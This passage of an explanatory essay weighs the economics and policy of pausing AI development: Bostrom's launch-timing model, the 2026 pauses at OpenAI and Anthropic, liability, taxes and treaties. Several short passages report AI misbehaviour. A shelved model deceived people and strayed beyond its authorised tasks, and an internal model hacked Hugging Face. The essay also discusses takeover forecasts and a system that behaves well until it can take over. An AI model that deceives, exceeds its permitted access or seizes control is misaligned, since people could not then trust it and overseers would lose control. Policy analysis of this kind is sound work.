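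2PM concludes that slowing down is usually a mistake, and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* suggests that slower AI progress may be the biggest risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model doesn't support conclusions this strong. Its main result is about speeding up all technology together, whereas an investment pause would slow AI and leave most other research alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which danger grows with technology while safety measures improve by a fixed amount each year. In that case, speeding up technology can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. They also say that their results are not an argument against regulating how people use risky technologies.

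According to the discussion in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, if today's risk is low and AI would raise it to a very high peak, hurrying towards that peak is a bad idea unless there is good reason to expect safety afterwards. The discussion also suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth the same, which is what most people worried about extinction have asked for.

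The case for delaying AI depends on whether the danger of building it falls faster than other dangers accumulate. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would carry a 10% risk today, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting removes one percentage point. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, that reduction is ten times the risk added by waiting. Waiting stays worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1%, which takes 22 years. This calculation considers only humanity's survival and leaves out what people alive today would miss in those 22 years, including greater wealth and perhaps longer lives.

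### What people should risk for wealth and longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Suppose it raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the 1% risk of extinction cancels out the 10% gain. People reach that point as they get richer, and much sooner if γ is high.

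| γ | How long people should run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Jones also finds that people should accept a risk of about one in three when γ = 1, and very little risk at higher values of γ.

A high γ therefore makes both investors and society more cautious. At γ = 1, investors keep investing and society should accept a large gamble, while at γ = 2, investors may stop and society should accept little danger. But investors who stop would do so even if the explosion were perfectly safe, so an investment pause doesn't indicate whether a project is safe or deadly.

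The tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lets people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. With the same numbers at γ = 2, unlimited consumption would raise a person's yearly wellbeing only from 6 units to 7, so a single gamble for unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. If success also doubled everyone's remaining years of life, the limit would be 57%.

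### Bostrom's case for a short pause near the end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom stresses that other considerations would also matter in a final judgement.

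In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any P below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, P would have to be below 33%.

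"Never" is rarely the only alternative, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The model uses a constant yearly chance of dying of 1 in 40 before launch (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 afterwards (m₁). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

where k is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. In that case the model says to launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone. If the risk falls by half each year, it says to wait until about 3%. The waits are as follows:

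| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and if progress is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. Bostrom also finds that people should usually wait longer if they value each year 3% less than the one before, because centuries of extra life then count for less. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

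The recommendation to pause near the end comes from a version in which safety progress changes speed. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems, so progress is moderate. Once AGI exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and then 2% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which covers both fast periods and lowers the risk to about 10%.

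If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they should often hurry. If AGI would normally take another five years and the initial risk is 20%, the model recommends reaching it immediately, if that were possible, and then pausing for 1.3 years. Bostrom describes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An investment pause would instead slow the approach to AGI, when safety research is least productive. Once AGI existed, its owners might no longer need outside investors.

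Safety tests improve the outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, though only modestly. In one, they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and delay launch by a year and a half. In another, they bring launch forward by two years because some systems turn out to be safe enough already.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people alive today will die decades from now, and the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. A delay of a year or two would therefore see about a third as many deaths as the model assumes. With the actual death rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the risk at which it is best to launch drops from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait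 rises from eight months to as much as 11 years, though it would be somewhat shorter in practice because death rates would rise as today's population aged.

Someone who cares about future generations would wait even longer, because extinction would deprive all of them of life, while a delay would do them little harm. For that person, the harm from each year of waiting is closer to the background risk of 0.1% a year than to the death rate. Bostrom deliberately leaves this perspective for later work. People might also deny that a benefit to the average person justifies a government in exposing everyone to a one-in-five chance of death, especially since the young would risk far more of their normal lives than the old.

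The model also has a single decision-maker who can pause and restart at will. In a race, the developer that reaches AGI first may not be able to hold back for 1.3 years. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The world could also become more dangerous during the wait if nearly finished AI systems helped people make weapons. If the death rate doubled when AGI became available, the model's pauses would be shorter.

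Others want a pause to begin sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. If that forecast is right, the world is already close to the stage at which stopping is best under Bostrom's model.

### The companies that held back in 2026

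OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately paused in the autumn of 2026, at different stages of development. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI shelved it and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

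Anthropic instead put off training a model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the start of the main training stage from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

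The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is probably partly because other companies kept working and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

Even a delay of two or three days could be valuable to the world. If each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, 2.5 days lower it by about 68 in a million, which would save about 550,000 lives on average. At the earlier figure of $8 billion for each one-in-a-million cut, that reduction is worth nearly $550 billion to humanity, but a company like the large firm in the earlier example would count only about $140 million of it. But about 425,000 people die in 2.5 days, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. The delay therefore helps people alive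 today only if safety work is making fairly quick progress.

Both companies also had selfish reasons to hold back. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, and better security protects a company's most valuable product from theft. Neither decision resembles an investment pause. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

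Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where it described losing ground to competitors as a risk for investors. Funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement, so the price rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the pause. Tech Trenches still believes some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

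### Taxes, liability and public money

One of economists' standard remedies for harm that a company imposes on others is a tax equal to the harm. In the earlier example, a company turned down a $50 million safety test that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, because the company would gain only $7 million from it. If the company had to pay $8 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction it created, it would buy the test. It would do so even if the tax were a hundredth of that rate.

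The tax would make firms count other people's lives, but nobody knows how to measure the amount due. A company with a 1% chance of killing everyone would owe $80 trillion at the full rate, which amounts to a ban, and $800 billion at a hundredth of that rate. It would argue that its risk was close to zero. A government could tax computing power instead. That would slow development, but a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one, and Pinter found that taxing the wrong industry's capacity could make people worse off.

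Liability law doesn't require a forecast, because companies pay after the harm has happened. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* featured a debate about whether ordinary product liability would be enough.

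Since nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, liability can discourage only smaller disasters. Even for those, it is too weak if the damage exceeds what the company owns. If a disaster killed a million people and each death were valued at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of that, so it has reason to take only a tenth of the sensible precautions. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the gap, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

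Courts could charge extra for near misses instead. Suppose a company's methods cause a serious but survivable incident in one year out of ten, and the million-death disaster in one year out of 10,000. The disaster then costs an average of $1 billion a year, and the company would bear that cost if it paid an additional $10 billion for each smaller incident. One near miss happened in 2026, when an internal OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* mentions. But this approach works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over would produce no near misses for a court to punish.

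Public money suits a different problem, which is that nobody can charge the whole world for safety research. In the example, a government could get the $50 million test done by paying the company's $43 million shortfall, and the test would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans alone. ChinaTalk's discussion of who could inspect AI companies mentions a budget of only $10 million for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Its work would be worth that much if it lowered the risk of extinction by three in a billion.

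Government spending may partly replace what companies would have spent, as contributions did in the fireworks example. Some alignment research also makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. A research grant doesn't make a company wait, so where safety requires restraint, somebody has to persuade or compel every leading developer to hold back.

### Binding rules and treaties

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but a rule that applies to all of them prevents much of that loss. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 had signed it by the time Fist and Khan examined the case for it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* In November, Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, independent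 testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.

Such a wait would resemble the start of Bostrom's pause. If safety work on a new system lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year, 60 to 90 days would remove between 18% and 26% of it. Between 10 and 15 million people would die of ordinary causes in that time. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the wait would save more lives than it lost as long as the initial risk was above about 0.7%. The weak point of this calculation is the 70% rate, which Bostrom assumed for illustration.

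Amodei expects the right choices to make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Fist and Khan worry that slowing down would delay benefits that advanced AI could bring, such as new cures and cheap robotic labour. They recommend that the government prepare now with policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace, though he still preferred pacing to a full pause.

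The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would give the government emergency power to shut systems down. thezvi complained in *AI #179 Part 2* that the original bill didn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below a set level, and that enforcement depended on one official who might not be interested in enforcing it. By December, a revised version still set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. A law like this would tell the public more about the danger but leave each company with most of its reasons to race. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already, with little preparation, make American companies pace their development.

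American law cannot bind China, so rules that prevent free-riding between companies may not prevent it between countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

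Two groups have nevertheless proposed international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making companies more open about it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the plan as cooperation between the United States and China on a temporary pause, and notes that critics dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

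If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the plan would delay it by 12 years. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the delay adds about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so anyone concerned only with humanity's survival should support the plan if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than that. People alive today could need a much larger reduction to benefit from the plan. At today's death rate, ordinary causes would kill about 9% of them in 12 years, and a successful superintelligence might have saved most of those lives. To make up for those deaths, the plan would have to lower the risk by roughly nine points.

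A treaty would also have to deter cheating. Inspectors might prove to each country that the other has stopped, but if either would still gain by going ahead alone, the treaty would need penalties as well. The benefits would have to be large and obvious to both governments, as they were with the ozone layer.

The United States could take a shorter pause without a treaty by giving up part of its lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month lead would cover the first 3.6 months of Bostrom's pause, when safety work is most productive, but even a twelve-month lead would fall short of the full 1.3 years. American companies would have to pause together, because the leading one is only a few months ahead of the others. They would also have to reach the critical stage with their lead over China intact and recognise that they had reached it.
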